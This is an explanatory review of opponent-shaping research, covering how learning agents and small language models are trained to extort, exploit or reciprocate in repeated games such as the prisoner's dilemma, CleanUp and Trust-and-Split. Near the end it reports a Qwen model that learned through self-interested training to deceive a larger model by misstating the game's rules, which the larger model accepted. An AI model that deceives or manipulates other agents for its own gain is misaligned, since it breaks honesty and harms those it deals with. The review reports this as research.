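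The same comparison gave similar results in CleanUp-lite, a game about a shared resource. Two agents move on a grid of 20 squares with an orchard along one side and a river along the other. Each apple an agent picks is worth 1, and cleaning the river earns nothing. At every step, a new apple grows with probability 1 − P/3, where P is the number of polluted squares, so nothing grows once three are polluted. The game starts in that state, and new dirt keeps appearing. Each agent does better when the other does the cleaning. An agent can also zap a nearby opponent, which usually freezes it for five steps.

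COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained with the M-FOS rule or the ordinary gradient. They got naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning, yet these partners earned more than the other agents' naive partners. When playing each other, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped less than the other trained agents did.

### Shaping a language model

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extends the meta-game to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Transformers, the networks behind these models, have no running memory like Shaper's, so ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt. Each prompt states the payoffs and asks for a one-letter move. It also gives the last joint move as history and, as context, a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, such as CC 1, CD 1, DC 2 and DD 3. A naive learner's prompt leaves out the count.

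Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, and PPO adjusted a small set of added weights. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, in five parallel games. The naive learner updated after every episode and the shaper only after the trial. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, and a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. After training, the pairs averaged the following payoffs per round:

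| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The first result goes beyond extortion, because the partner earned less than the 1 it could have got by defecting. If it had earned at least 1, the shaper could have averaged at most 3.67. The partner kept cooperating even when the shaper almost always defected. The shaper brought this about gradually, first cutting its own cooperation sharply, then holding it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reducing it almost to zero. The results hardly changed when the partner started out less cooperative, but a prompt that showed the payoffs as a table lowered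 the shaper's average to 3.50 and raised the partner's to 0.53.

It is less clear why the partner kept cooperating. It may have stopped trying anything else. When the researchers listed the actions in reverse order, both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs neither changed until the researchers rewarded exploration. The extra information in the shaper's prompt doesn't explain the cooperation by itself, because two naive learners still ended in mutual defection when one of them saw a count of the current episode's outcomes. But that control used the naive learner's training settings, while the shaper in the main experiment had a tenth of its partner's learning rate and a much tighter limit on each update. The control therefore doesn't separate the effect of planning over a whole trial from the effect of learning more slowly.

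The last two rows show shaping that benefits both players. In the stag hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and two hare hunters get 1 each. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Mutual cooperation is then the shaper's best outcome, so it no longer faces a dilemma. Such a shaper can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but a selfish shaper in the original game exploited its partner. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs didn't produce mutual cooperation either, because the shaper then had reason to cooperate whatever its partner did, and the partner could defect freely.

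### The cost of watching others learn

These methods avoid LOLA's second derivatives but need a great deal of experience. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified M-FOS that keeps a separate table entry for every situation in the meta-game and faces only naive learners. They prove an upper bound on the number of steps in which this agent falls noticeably short of the best policy. When the agent judges its partner by past moves, the bound grows in proportion to

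(|S||A|)^(2nh),

where |S||A| is the number of combinations of situation and action in the ordinary game, n the number of players and h the number of past steps the agent takes into account. A single round of matching pennies has one situation, two actions and two players, so the bound grows as 16^h. In experiments with two, three and four remembered steps, the training time grew roughly as predicted. At ten steps the factor would be about a trillion, and Fung and colleagues could not run their algorithm on any of Lu and colleagues' larger games. This doesn't prove that shaping always costs so much. The bound is an upper limit for a method that learns about each situation separately, and a neural network can carry over what it has learned to similar situations.

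Even with neural networks, a shaper usually has to watch many partners learn from the beginning. To learn to shape naive learners in the short prisoner's dilemma, a COALA-PG agent made 3,000 updates and met 128 new learners before each, or 384,000 learners in total. In CleanUp-lite, beginners would have needed too many episodes to become competent within a trial, so the naive partners in the mixed groups started as copies of the trained agents. Outside a simulation, a partner can't be reset and made to learn again. ShapeLLM seems to work without resets, since the paper describes setting up the two models only once, at the start of training. But the researchers tested each shaper only with the partner it had trained with, so the payoffs don't show whether it could shape another.

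The language model experiments also restrict the players the most. They cover one small model and five games with two actions each, and the players can't talk. A larger model that could bargain, or explain why it was refusing to cooperate, might be harder to shape or better at shaping others.

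## How mutual extortion turns into cooperation, and why the mix of partners matters

M-FOS agents learned to extort naive learners, then learned to cooperate once they trained against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* attributes this reversal to two gradients that push a shaper in different directions. The paper studies them in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, this time without subtracting 2 from the payoffs, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. The agents have memory-one policies, and the program computes every gradient exactly.

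Against a naive learner, a shaper keeps its policy fixed while the learner takes a series of gradient steps, then changes that policy to raise its total reward over the series. The gradient of this total, called the shaping gradient, includes the effect of the shaper's behaviour on what its partner learns. Against another shaper, it follows the ordinary gradient of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as a naive learner would. In a mixed group, it follows a weighted average of the two gradients.

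| Training partners | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learners | Shaping | Extortion, even from a start at pure defection |
| Another shaper, after both have learned to extort | Ordinary | Cooperation |
| Other shapers only, from the beginning | Ordinary | Defection |
| Naive learners and other shapers | Both | Shapers cooperate with each other |

### From defection to extortion

The ordinary gradient can't move two agents out of mutual defection, because neither rewards the other for cooperating. The shaping gradient offers a way out through naive learners, which start with random policies and so cooperate some of the time. If a shaper that always defects begins to return a little of that cooperation, the learner's incentive to cooperate, br − c, is still negative but closer to zero. That slows the learner's move toward defection, so the shaper collects b for longer.

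For an agent that always defects, the researchers found that the shaping gradient favours only one change, which is to cooperate more often after it has defected and its learning partner has cooperated. Cooperating in the opening round or after mutual defection would lower the agent's payoff without rewarding the partner for anything, and the agent never reaches the two situations that follow its own cooperation.

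The policies that shapers eventually learned were close to the zero-determinant extortion strategies of Press and Dyson. The researchers looked for the extortion strategy nearest to each of 64 learned policies and 64 random ones. Only the learned policies fitted well. An exact match was unlikely, because a shaper maximizes its reward over the whole time the learner is learning, while Press and Dyson's strategies concern only long-run payoffs.

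Lee and colleagues have since reproduced the extortion of naive learners with neural networks, using their own reconstruction of the paper's method, COALA-PG.

### From extortion to cooperation

An extortioner has to reciprocate, or its partner would have no incentive to cooperate. When two extortioners meet, each therefore gives the other an incentive to cooperate, and ordinary gradient updates are enough to move both toward cooperation.

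Two reactive extortioners with a factor of 3 (p = 5/7 and q = 0), for example, at first settle into mutual defection. But each is reciprocal enough to pass Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of 1/2, and the slope for q is (2 × 5/7 − 1) / (1 − 25/49), or about 0.88, so both begin to forgive. Forgiveness brings back some cooperation, so p affects payoffs again and rises too. With small steps, the pair moves along an arc to p = 1 and q = 2/7, which is generous tit-for-tat. The players now cooperate fully, and their payoffs have risen from 0 to 1.

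By the same calculation, two identical players who start with an extortion factor above about 4.6 stop short of full cooperation. Harsher extortioners reciprocate less, and growing forgiveness reduces their reciprocity further before p rises enough to offset this. Their reciprocity falls to 1/2, where the gradient vanishes.

Extortioners that stop learning don't move from mutual extortion to cooperation. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners scored slightly lower with copies of themselves than naive learners did with other naive learners. M-FOS agents trained on Lu and colleagues' schedule averaged 2.99 per round in a game where mutual cooperation scores 3.

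### Why shapers need naive learners

A schedule that moves from naive partners to shapers is one way to combine the two gradients. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* reports that a fixed mixture of the two also works. Across 32 runs, shapers that trained with both naive learners and each other typically learned to cooperate with each other, while shapers that trained only with each other kept defecting.

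With memory-one policies, the shapers-only group fails almost by definition. These agents follow only the ordinary gradient, so they are effectively naive learners and fail in the familiar way that independent gradient learners do. The paper's experiments with neural networks are a stronger test, because those agents remember earlier episodes and could in principle notice a partner changing. In these experiments, three quarters of a shaper's partners were naive learners, and the shaper was not told which kind it was facing. Removing the naive learners again prevented cooperation. A shaper updates only after a whole trial, so two shapers never see each other learn during a trial.

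Training with a mix of partners can lead agents to cooperate even if they start out defecting. In eight runs, every probability of cooperating started at about 1%. The agents soon learned to shape naive learners, but took longer to cooperate with each other. The ordinary gradient, not the shaping gradient, pushed them to cooperate in the opening round once the other shapers had begun to reciprocate.

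Mutual tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in the mixed group either. Agents that started from tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other, but they moved to policies that made naive learners cooperate sooner. So this kind of training produces agents that reciprocate with each other and extort naive learners, and the opportunity to extort helps keep the group from defecting. This mix differs from the one that rescued cooperation among Wolfe and Plotkin's naive learners, who varied in learning rate and had no foresight.

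Lee and colleagues tried to replicate the mixed-group result and failed. Their reconstruction scored 0.035 on a check where they had set the pass mark at 0.5, and it failed again with the original number of optimizer steps. The original code is not public, so the fault could lie in the reconstruction. Their attempt used neural networks and sampled play, so it doesn't test the calculations with exact gradients.

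Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns an update rule by playing naive learners, copies of itself and fixed strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16% of rounds with a naive learner that cooperated in 93%, while two copies cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds. These results fit the account, but the copies' cooperation can be explained without mutual extortion. When copies trained together, the researchers credited each with the average of their two rewards, which removes the dilemma between them.

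### Why LOLA needs a short look-ahead

LOLA agents learn to cooperate without any naive learners in the group, because each simulates one, starting from its partner's current policy.

If the simulated learner takes only a few steps, it stays close to the real partner, which is also learning to extort. The slope then has two useful parts. One measures how the agent can influence a learner, and moves the agent out of defection. The other measures how the agent should respond to a partner much like its real one, and moves the agent from extortion towards cooperation.

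When an agent simulates many of its partner's learning steps, the simulated partner ends up far from the real one. The agent then prepares for a partner that has already given in, and its update doesn't account for the fact that the real one hasn't. Both agents try to extort each other and earn little.

Low rewards alone don't distinguish extortion from plain defection, so *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* includes a test that does. The researchers froze a policy learned with 20 look-ahead steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms, which it would have had no incentive to do against a player that always defects.

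They then added the ordinary gradient to LOLA's update, which improved the rewards of agents with long look-aheads. The weight on the ordinary gradient was 25% at three look-ahead steps, 40% at ten and 60% at twenty. The weight therefore needed tuning, but its increase fits the explanation that an agent needs more of the missing gradient as the simulated learner moves further away.

Look-ahead can also be too short. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, the very low look-ahead rate led to defection because it left the shaping part too weak to overcome the ordinary pull towards defection.

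### In-context learning in place of the naive learner

In all these experiments, the researchers had to supply the naive learner, either as a real partner or as a simulation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, by an overlapping group of researchers at Google, proposes that ordinary agents can fill this role themselves through in-context learning, adapting to the history of the current episode without changing their parameters.

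When an agent adapts within an episode, its partner can influence what it learns. An ordinary policy gradient is enough for the partner to discover this, because that gradient credits an early move with its effect on later rewards in the same episode, including rewards that come from the other agent's adaptation. Each agent can thus be a naive learner on the fast timescale of the episode while also learning to shape the other's behavior on the slow timescale of parameter updates.

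The researchers used the same payoffs and episodes of 100 rounds. Each learning agent was a small recurrent network that saw the whole history of the episode. It played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one policy whose five probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1. It was not told which kind of partner it faced and had to work that out from the moves.

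They tried two learning algorithms, A2C and their own Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the whole record of a game: the players' moves, the rewards and the agent's own next action. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds following each possible action. If p(a | h) is the network's prediction of how likely the agent is to choose action a after history h, and Q(h, a) is the average reward in the simulations, the agent chooses a with a probability proportional to

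p(a | h) · exp(βQ(h, a)).

With β = 0.01, an advantage of 10 points in the simulations raises the odds of an action by only about 10%. But after each batch of 20,000 games, the researchers retrained the network from scratch on all the games so far. The network then predicts the slightly improved behaviour as the agent's habit, and the next batch improves on it again. (The paper relates the points where this process settles to subjective embedded equilibria, in which each agent does as well as it can according to its own model.)

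With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other across ten runs. The researchers rebuilt the process one step at a time to find out why.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. It learned to identify its partner's policy during an episode and switch to the best reply. Most random partners don't reward cooperation (among reactive policies, only one in eight does), so such an agent needs evidence of reciprocity before it has reason to cooperate.
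2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, steering its adaptation towards unfair cooperation.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within an episode, and the parameter updates then reinforced it.

The results were less uniform than this sequence suggests. In the second step, the PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 per round, which was more than its partner received but less than the 1 it would have received from mutual cooperation, so it extorted its partner without exploiting it. The A2C agent averaged about 1.25 with a more irregular strategy. In the third step, pairs of PPI agents moved steadily to cooperation, but some of the five A2C pairs cooperated at first and later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

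Partway through training, learning agents in the full mixture showed the same pattern. They tried to extort each other early in an episode and cooperated more later, and they defected heavily against partners that turned out not to reciprocate.

### What happens when agents know whom they face

Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the random memory-one partners, so that each agent trained only against another learner. It also collapsed when they kept these partners but told the agent whom it was facing, by giving it the exact probabilities of a memory-one partner or a row of zeros for another learner.

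The paper concludes that in-context inference is critical. An agent with only one kind of partner has little to infer, and an agent that already knows its partner's policy doesn't need to infer it, so neither learns to adapt in a way that others can shape.

The second change has another possible effect, which the experiment doesn't separate from this one. A label lets an agent keep two unrelated policies, one for memory-one partners and one for learners. Its experience with memory-one partners then need not affect how it treats learners, so two learners can end up as if they trained only with each other. Without the label, an agent that has learned to reward reciprocity in memory-one partners will tend to treat learners the same way until it can tell them apart. Giving agents a label that identifies learners but doesn't describe the other partners' policies could distinguish the two explanations.

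Information about identity also reduced cooperation in a quite different experiment. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained groups of 32 neural-network Q-learners that chose their own partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they saw the last five or ten moves, cooperation exceeded 50%, and the effect of identity was no longer statistically clear over 20 runs. Son and colleagues explain that knowing identities helped defectors find unconditional cooperators and avoid partners that retaliated. Because this mechanism doesn't involve extortion, the result is a parallel rather than a replication.

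Inferring a partner's intentions can also undermine cooperation when agents sometimes make moves they didn't choose. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), agents estimate each other's intentions from their moves. An accidental defection can lead one agent to retaliate, and the other then correctly reads the retaliation as hostile and retaliates in turn. The suspicion doesn't spread to a fixed tit-for-tat player, which has no beliefs to revise. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* learned by a different method, but they also keep adapting to each other. Their game carries out every move as chosen, so it doesn't test whether accidental defections would undermine their cooperation.

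### Whether the method scales

The same paper calls training against varied partners a scalable path to cooperation because it needs no second derivatives, no model of the partner's learning rule and no separate group of naive learners. Language models already learn in context, and developers already train them with similar algorithms. Alexander Meulemans, who co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on learning-aware agents, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect with standard methods such as GRPO, a policy gradient method for language models. He suggested varying the partners' system prompts, fine-tuned parameters or policies.

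VentureBeat describes the technique as training a language model agent, but the experiments were much narrower. The agents were recurrent networks with 128 hidden units, and they played only the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one set of payoffs. They didn't communicate, and each had only two actions.

The fixed length of the game is a particular concern. Every episode lasted exactly 100 rounds, and in a game with a known end, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The researchers fixed the length to save computation, and thought that with networks this small it was close enough to an endless game. A larger model that could count the rounds might learn to defect in the last one, then in the one before, and so on. Cooperation in these experiments may therefore depend partly on the agents' limitations, so the results may not carry over to more capable agents. Ending episodes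 at random would remove this problem.

It is also unclear how varied the partners must be. Random memory-one policies range from unconditional defection to near tit-for-tat, so an agent that adapts to them earns more than one that doesn't. Copies of a language model with different prompts might behave much more alike. The two naive language models trained in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* had no varied partners and ended in mutual defection, as this account would predict, but their prompts also included only the previous round. Language model agents may also be able to tell who their partner is from a name or a system prompt, which resembles the condition in which cooperation collapsed.

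## Learning reciprocity from the other agent's advantages, up to language models

Agents can learn shaping on their own by training against varied partners. Shaping can also be built into the learning rule. This takes much less computation if an agent tries to influence which actions are worthwhile for its partner instead of predicting how the partner's parameters will change.

### LOQA

LOQA, short for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, was the first method of this kind to work well in the Coin Game. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, assume that Agent 2 is likelier to take an action the more reward it can expect from it:

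π̂₂(a₂ | s) = exp Q₂(s, a₂) / Σ exp Q₂(s, a′).

Q₂(s, a₂) is an action value, as in Q-learning, and the sum runs over all of Agent 2's possible actions a′. The action value depends on how Agent 1 will respond, so Agent 1 can change Agent 2's predicted behaviour by changing its own policy.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, suppose that Agent 2 will play at random after this round and hardly discounts the future. Cooperating now lowers its immediate payoff by 1 and raises its later payoff by 2r, where r is Agent 1's degree of reciprocity, so its action value for cooperating minus that for defecting is 2r − 1. If Agent 1 ignores Agent 2's moves (r = 0), the formula gives Agent 2 a 27% probability of cooperating. If Agent 1 plays tit-for-tat (r = 1), the probability is 73%. LOQA, unlike LOLA, needs no simulated learning step because it assumes that behaviour depends directly on the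 action values.

LOQA adds a second term, for the partner's actions, to the ordinary policy gradient:

A₁ ∇₁[log π₁(a₁ | s) + log π̂₂(a₂ | s)].

A₁, Agent 1's advantage, is how much better the round turned out for Agent 1 than it does on average in that situation. If Agent 2's action benefited Agent 1, the second term changes Agent 1's policy so that repeating that action becomes more rewarding for Agent 2.

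In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in about 15 minutes on one GPU. They did not reach it exactly, partly because the formula never predicts cooperation with certainty. Once the agents nearly always cooperated, they also had few defections to learn from and became less likely to retaliate.

In the Coin Game, two LOQA agents scored 0.3 per step, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, LOQA scored −0.05 after two hours of training, similar to POLA's −0.03 after eight. On grids up to 6 by 6, every LOQA run met the researchers' strictest standard for cooperating with a copy of itself and resisting a defector, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 by 3. The comparison may favor LOQA somewhat, because the researchers enlarged its training batches for these tests but kept the other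 two methods' published settings.

LOQA can't shape a partner whose behaviour doesn't follow its action values. The experiments trained LOQA agents only against current and earlier copies of themselves, so they don't show whether LOQA can shape a different kind of learner.

### Deriving Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce LOQA's second term to a product of advantages. They assume that each agent learns to maximize its own reward and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly it prefers better actions. The derivation has four steps:

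1. Start with LOQA's second term at time k, which is A₁(k) times the slope of log π̂₂.
2. Replace log π̂₂ with βQ₂. The two differ only by an amount that depends on the situation and not on the action. Since A₁ averages zero in every situation, that amount has no effect on average.
3. Work out how Agent 1 can change Q₂. Its later moves are its response to what Agent 2 did at time k. By the usual policy gradient formula, a move at a later time t contributes A₂(t) ∇₁ log π₁(a₁(t)), suitably discounted.
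4. Collect all the terms that concern the same move at time t.

The result is an ordinary policy gradient in which a modified advantage, A*, replaces A₁:

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier times k < t.

The sum measures how well the game has gone for Agent 1 so far, with recent rounds counting most. The extra term reinforces moves that benefit Agent 2 if the game has gone well for Agent 1, and moves that harm Agent 2 if it has gone badly. An agent can calculate both from games it has already played, without second derivatives or simulated updates.

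### A costly favour and a costly punishment

Suppose two players of the donation game have each been cooperating at random in half of all rounds. Agent 1 gets 1 more than its average payoff when Agent 2 cooperates, and 1 less when Agent 2 defects. If Agent 1 then cooperates, its own payoff is 0.5 below average and Agent 2's is 1 above.

With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and only one earlier round, the factor multiplying A₂ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if Agent 2 cooperated in that round. Cooperating in return therefore has a modified advantage of −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31. An Advantage Alignment agent learns to repeat this cooperation, which a naive learner would learn to avoid because its own advantage from cooperating is −0.5.

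In the donation game, a player that retaliates by defecting also raises its own immediate payoff. But suppose that Agent 1 could also give up 0.5 of its own payoff to lower Agent 2's by 1, much as agents in some grid games can zap each other. After Agent 2 defects, the factor is −0.81, so this punishment has a modified advantage of −0.5 + (−0.81) × (−1) = +0.31.

| Effect of the last round on Agent 1 | Agent 1's move now | A₁ | A₂ | A* |
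|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Costly favour | −0.5 | +1 | +0.31 |
| +1 | Costly punishment | −0.5 | −1 | −1.31 |
| −1 | Costly favour | −0.5 | +1 | −1.31 |
| −1 | Costly punishment | −0.5 | −1 | +0.31 |

The weight β has to be above about 0.62. Below that, the agent would lose more by returning the favour than the extra term would add, so it would learn not to return it.

The sum combines the effects of the partner's actions with those of luck and Agent 1's own actions. For example, if Agent 1 profits by defecting against a cooperator, the sum rises and the extra term favours later actions that help the partner. With more than two agents, the rule multiplies the same sum by the total of all the other agents' advantages, so an agent that has been treated badly by one agent learns to punish all the others too.

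Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's is also a product of advantages under a condition on the policy's parameters. They also prove that the extra term doesn't move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, because the actions players take there have no advantage over their average prospects. Permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't explain why the agents cooperate.

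### Results with small networks

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents with recurrent networks learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat. In a bargaining game, they cooperated with each other and resisted a partner that always demanded everything. But training in that game was unstable. Duque and colleagues evaluated each agent at the point in training where it had earned the most, which probably makes the method look more reliable than it was.

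The largest test of Advantage Alignment was Commons Harvest, a game in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of a trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a long-trained exploiter scores 1, the best of ten Advantage Alignment runs scored 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94.

The winning policy, at β = 1, relied on territory more than on returning favours. Agents guarded a bush, picked its apples with some restraint and zapped anyone who came near. At β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat as fast as possible. At β = 2, agents in most runs learned to leave some apples on every bush, which was best for the group but let greedy agents exploit them.

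Part of the cooperation may come from an error in the agents' estimates. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* that agents usually estimate their average prospects with a second network, the critic. While an agent is improving, its critic lags behind, so most rounds seem to go better than expected. The sum of past advantages is then positive on average, regardless of how the partner has behaved, and the extra term favours moves that benefit others. If βγ times this average equals 1, this is equivalent to training on summed rewards. The bias fades as the critic catches up, but by then it may have kept the agents out of mutual defection.

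The same paper tests Advantage Alignment in a simulated economy where companies can pay to reduce climate risk. With more than two companies and two investors, agents trained on summed rewards failed to find the policies that created the most total wealth. Advantage Alignment agents still did well with up to ten agents. The researchers think summed rewards make it too hard for each agent to detect the effect of its own actions.

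### Rewarding reciprocation directly

An agent can also receive an explicit reward for reciprocating. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) call such agents Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator estimates its partner's influence, meaning how much the partner's move changed the Reciprocator's expected reward compared with the partner's usual behaviour. This separates the partner's contribution from the Reciprocator's own, unlike the sum in Advantage Alignment.

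The Reciprocator keeps a balance B of favours and harms:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

The Reciprocator's extra reward in each round is B(t − 1) times its own influence on the partner. In the donation game example, the partner's cooperation adds 1 to the balance. If the Reciprocator then cooperates in return, it earns an extra reward of 1 × 1 = 1, more than the 0.5 that cooperating costs, and the balance falls by 1. A debt can therefore be repaid, and a single defection doesn't lead to endless punishment.

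In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients, a Reciprocator averaged −1.03 and its naive partner −1.06, both close to the score for full cooperation. M-FOS extorted Reciprocators only slightly, scoring −0.98 to their −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect mostly their own coins without self-play.

Cooperation with a naive learner was less stable when the agents learned from sampled play. As the learner became predictable, its moves no longer differed from its usual behaviour, so its measured influence fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the learner, and the learner defected more. The extra reward then brought both back to cooperation. Zhou and colleagues chose the weight of this reward by hand and suggest adjusting it during training.

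A Reciprocator has to see its partner's rewards to estimate its influence on them. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method of Morri and colleagues, doesn't require this. The agent predicts its partner's reply to each of its actions, then uses its own value function Q to judge the outcome from the partner's position:

Q_C = Q(s, a₁, a₂) + α Q(s, predicted reply, a₁).

Suppose a single round gives each agent 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With α = 1, the agent adds its partner's payoff to its own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in either case, which makes it easy to exploit. In the experiments, an agent that used only Q_C averaged 0.7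 against a PPO learner's 3.7.

For this reason, the agent also learns a hostile policy by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. It starts by cooperating and keeps a running total of how much less its partner's moves give it than a cooperator's would have. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. With this switch, the agent and a PPO learner together earned 5.99 per round out of a possible 6, even when the agent was still learning both policies during play. Two PPO learners together earned 2.

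Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, the game about picking apples and cleaning a river. The switching agent and a PPO partner together earned 16, compared with 18 for an agent that only cooperated and a PPO partner, and 14 for two PPO learners. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. The method also covers only two players so far.

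### Language models drift towards greedy play

Language models might seem less likely to end in mutual defection, because they start out with some cooperative habits learned from human text and later training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this in three games of ten rounds each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game.
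- **Split No-Comm.** Two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 apiece to each player, and both can see all the values. The players simultaneously state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for too many, they receive shares in proportion to their requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Two players divide ten coins after each privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before both make their requests. They see each other's hands and requests at the end of the round, so they can find out who lied.

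In Trust-and-Split, the players earn the highest combined score if they are honest and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 and the other gets 0, so over many rounds each averages 50. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO, each agent maximizing its own reward. In all three games, every family ended with the payoffs of greedy play, just as the naive language models in the ShapeLLM experiments ended in mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started with higher payoffs, which fell to this level during training. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and improved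 only to the level of greedy play. The trained agents usually told the truth about their hands in Trust-and-Split but still asked for all the coins.

Greedy training can also teach an agent to deceive. The researchers trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, and its advantage kept growing. It sometimes did this by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and in one published conversation it worked out the arithmetic in its reasoning without checking the rule.

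The result held across three runs, and a single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation. Both targets were 2025 models set to low reasoning effort, and neither could learn from one game to the next, so it is unclear how well the same strategy would work on stronger models or on models set to higher reasoning effort.

### Advantage Alignment in language models

To train language models to reciprocate, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment in two main ways. First, they replaced the critic with a comparison between games. They ran groups of K games with the same random seed, so that the players received the same hands or item values. An agent's advantage in round t of one game is

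A(t) = G(t) − average of G(t) in the other K − 1 games,

where G(t) is the agent's discounted reward from round t onwards. These advantages add up to exactly zero within each group. The lagging critic that may bias small networks towards cooperation therefore can't explain cooperation here.

Second, the agent played half its games against stored earlier versions of itself. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which made it practical to keep many versions. All the text an agent wrote in one turn received the same modified advantage.

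They applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B in eight runs per game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. The agents lost the first round against a constant defector and then defected. The table below gives average payoffs per round in the other two games, listed in the same order as the names. The payoffs for two full cooperators follow from the rules.

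| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two full cooperators | 127.5 each | 50 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

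In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed rules. Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so Piche and colleagues trained the cooperators to maximize the sum of both players' rewards and the greedy agents to maximize their own.

Against greedy partners, Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little, while cooperators lost a great deal. But Advantage Alignment agents did not fully reciprocate cooperation. In Split No-Comm, they partly exploited cooperators, earning more than mutual cooperation yields and leaving the cooperators with less.

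In each of these games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and the averages include them. If those two agents did as well against cooperators as ordinary greedy agents, the other six still exploited cooperators in Split No-Comm, averaging about 131 to the cooperators' 114. In Trust-and-Split, the same calculation gives about 43 for each side, so the two greedy runs could account for the whole difference.

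Piche and colleagues also froze their Advantage Alignment agents and trained a new Qwen model against them with GRPO. The new model learned to cooperate in Trust-and-Split, whereas the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit it. But the test used only one learning method, and a partner that plans ahead might still find a weakness, as with POLA.

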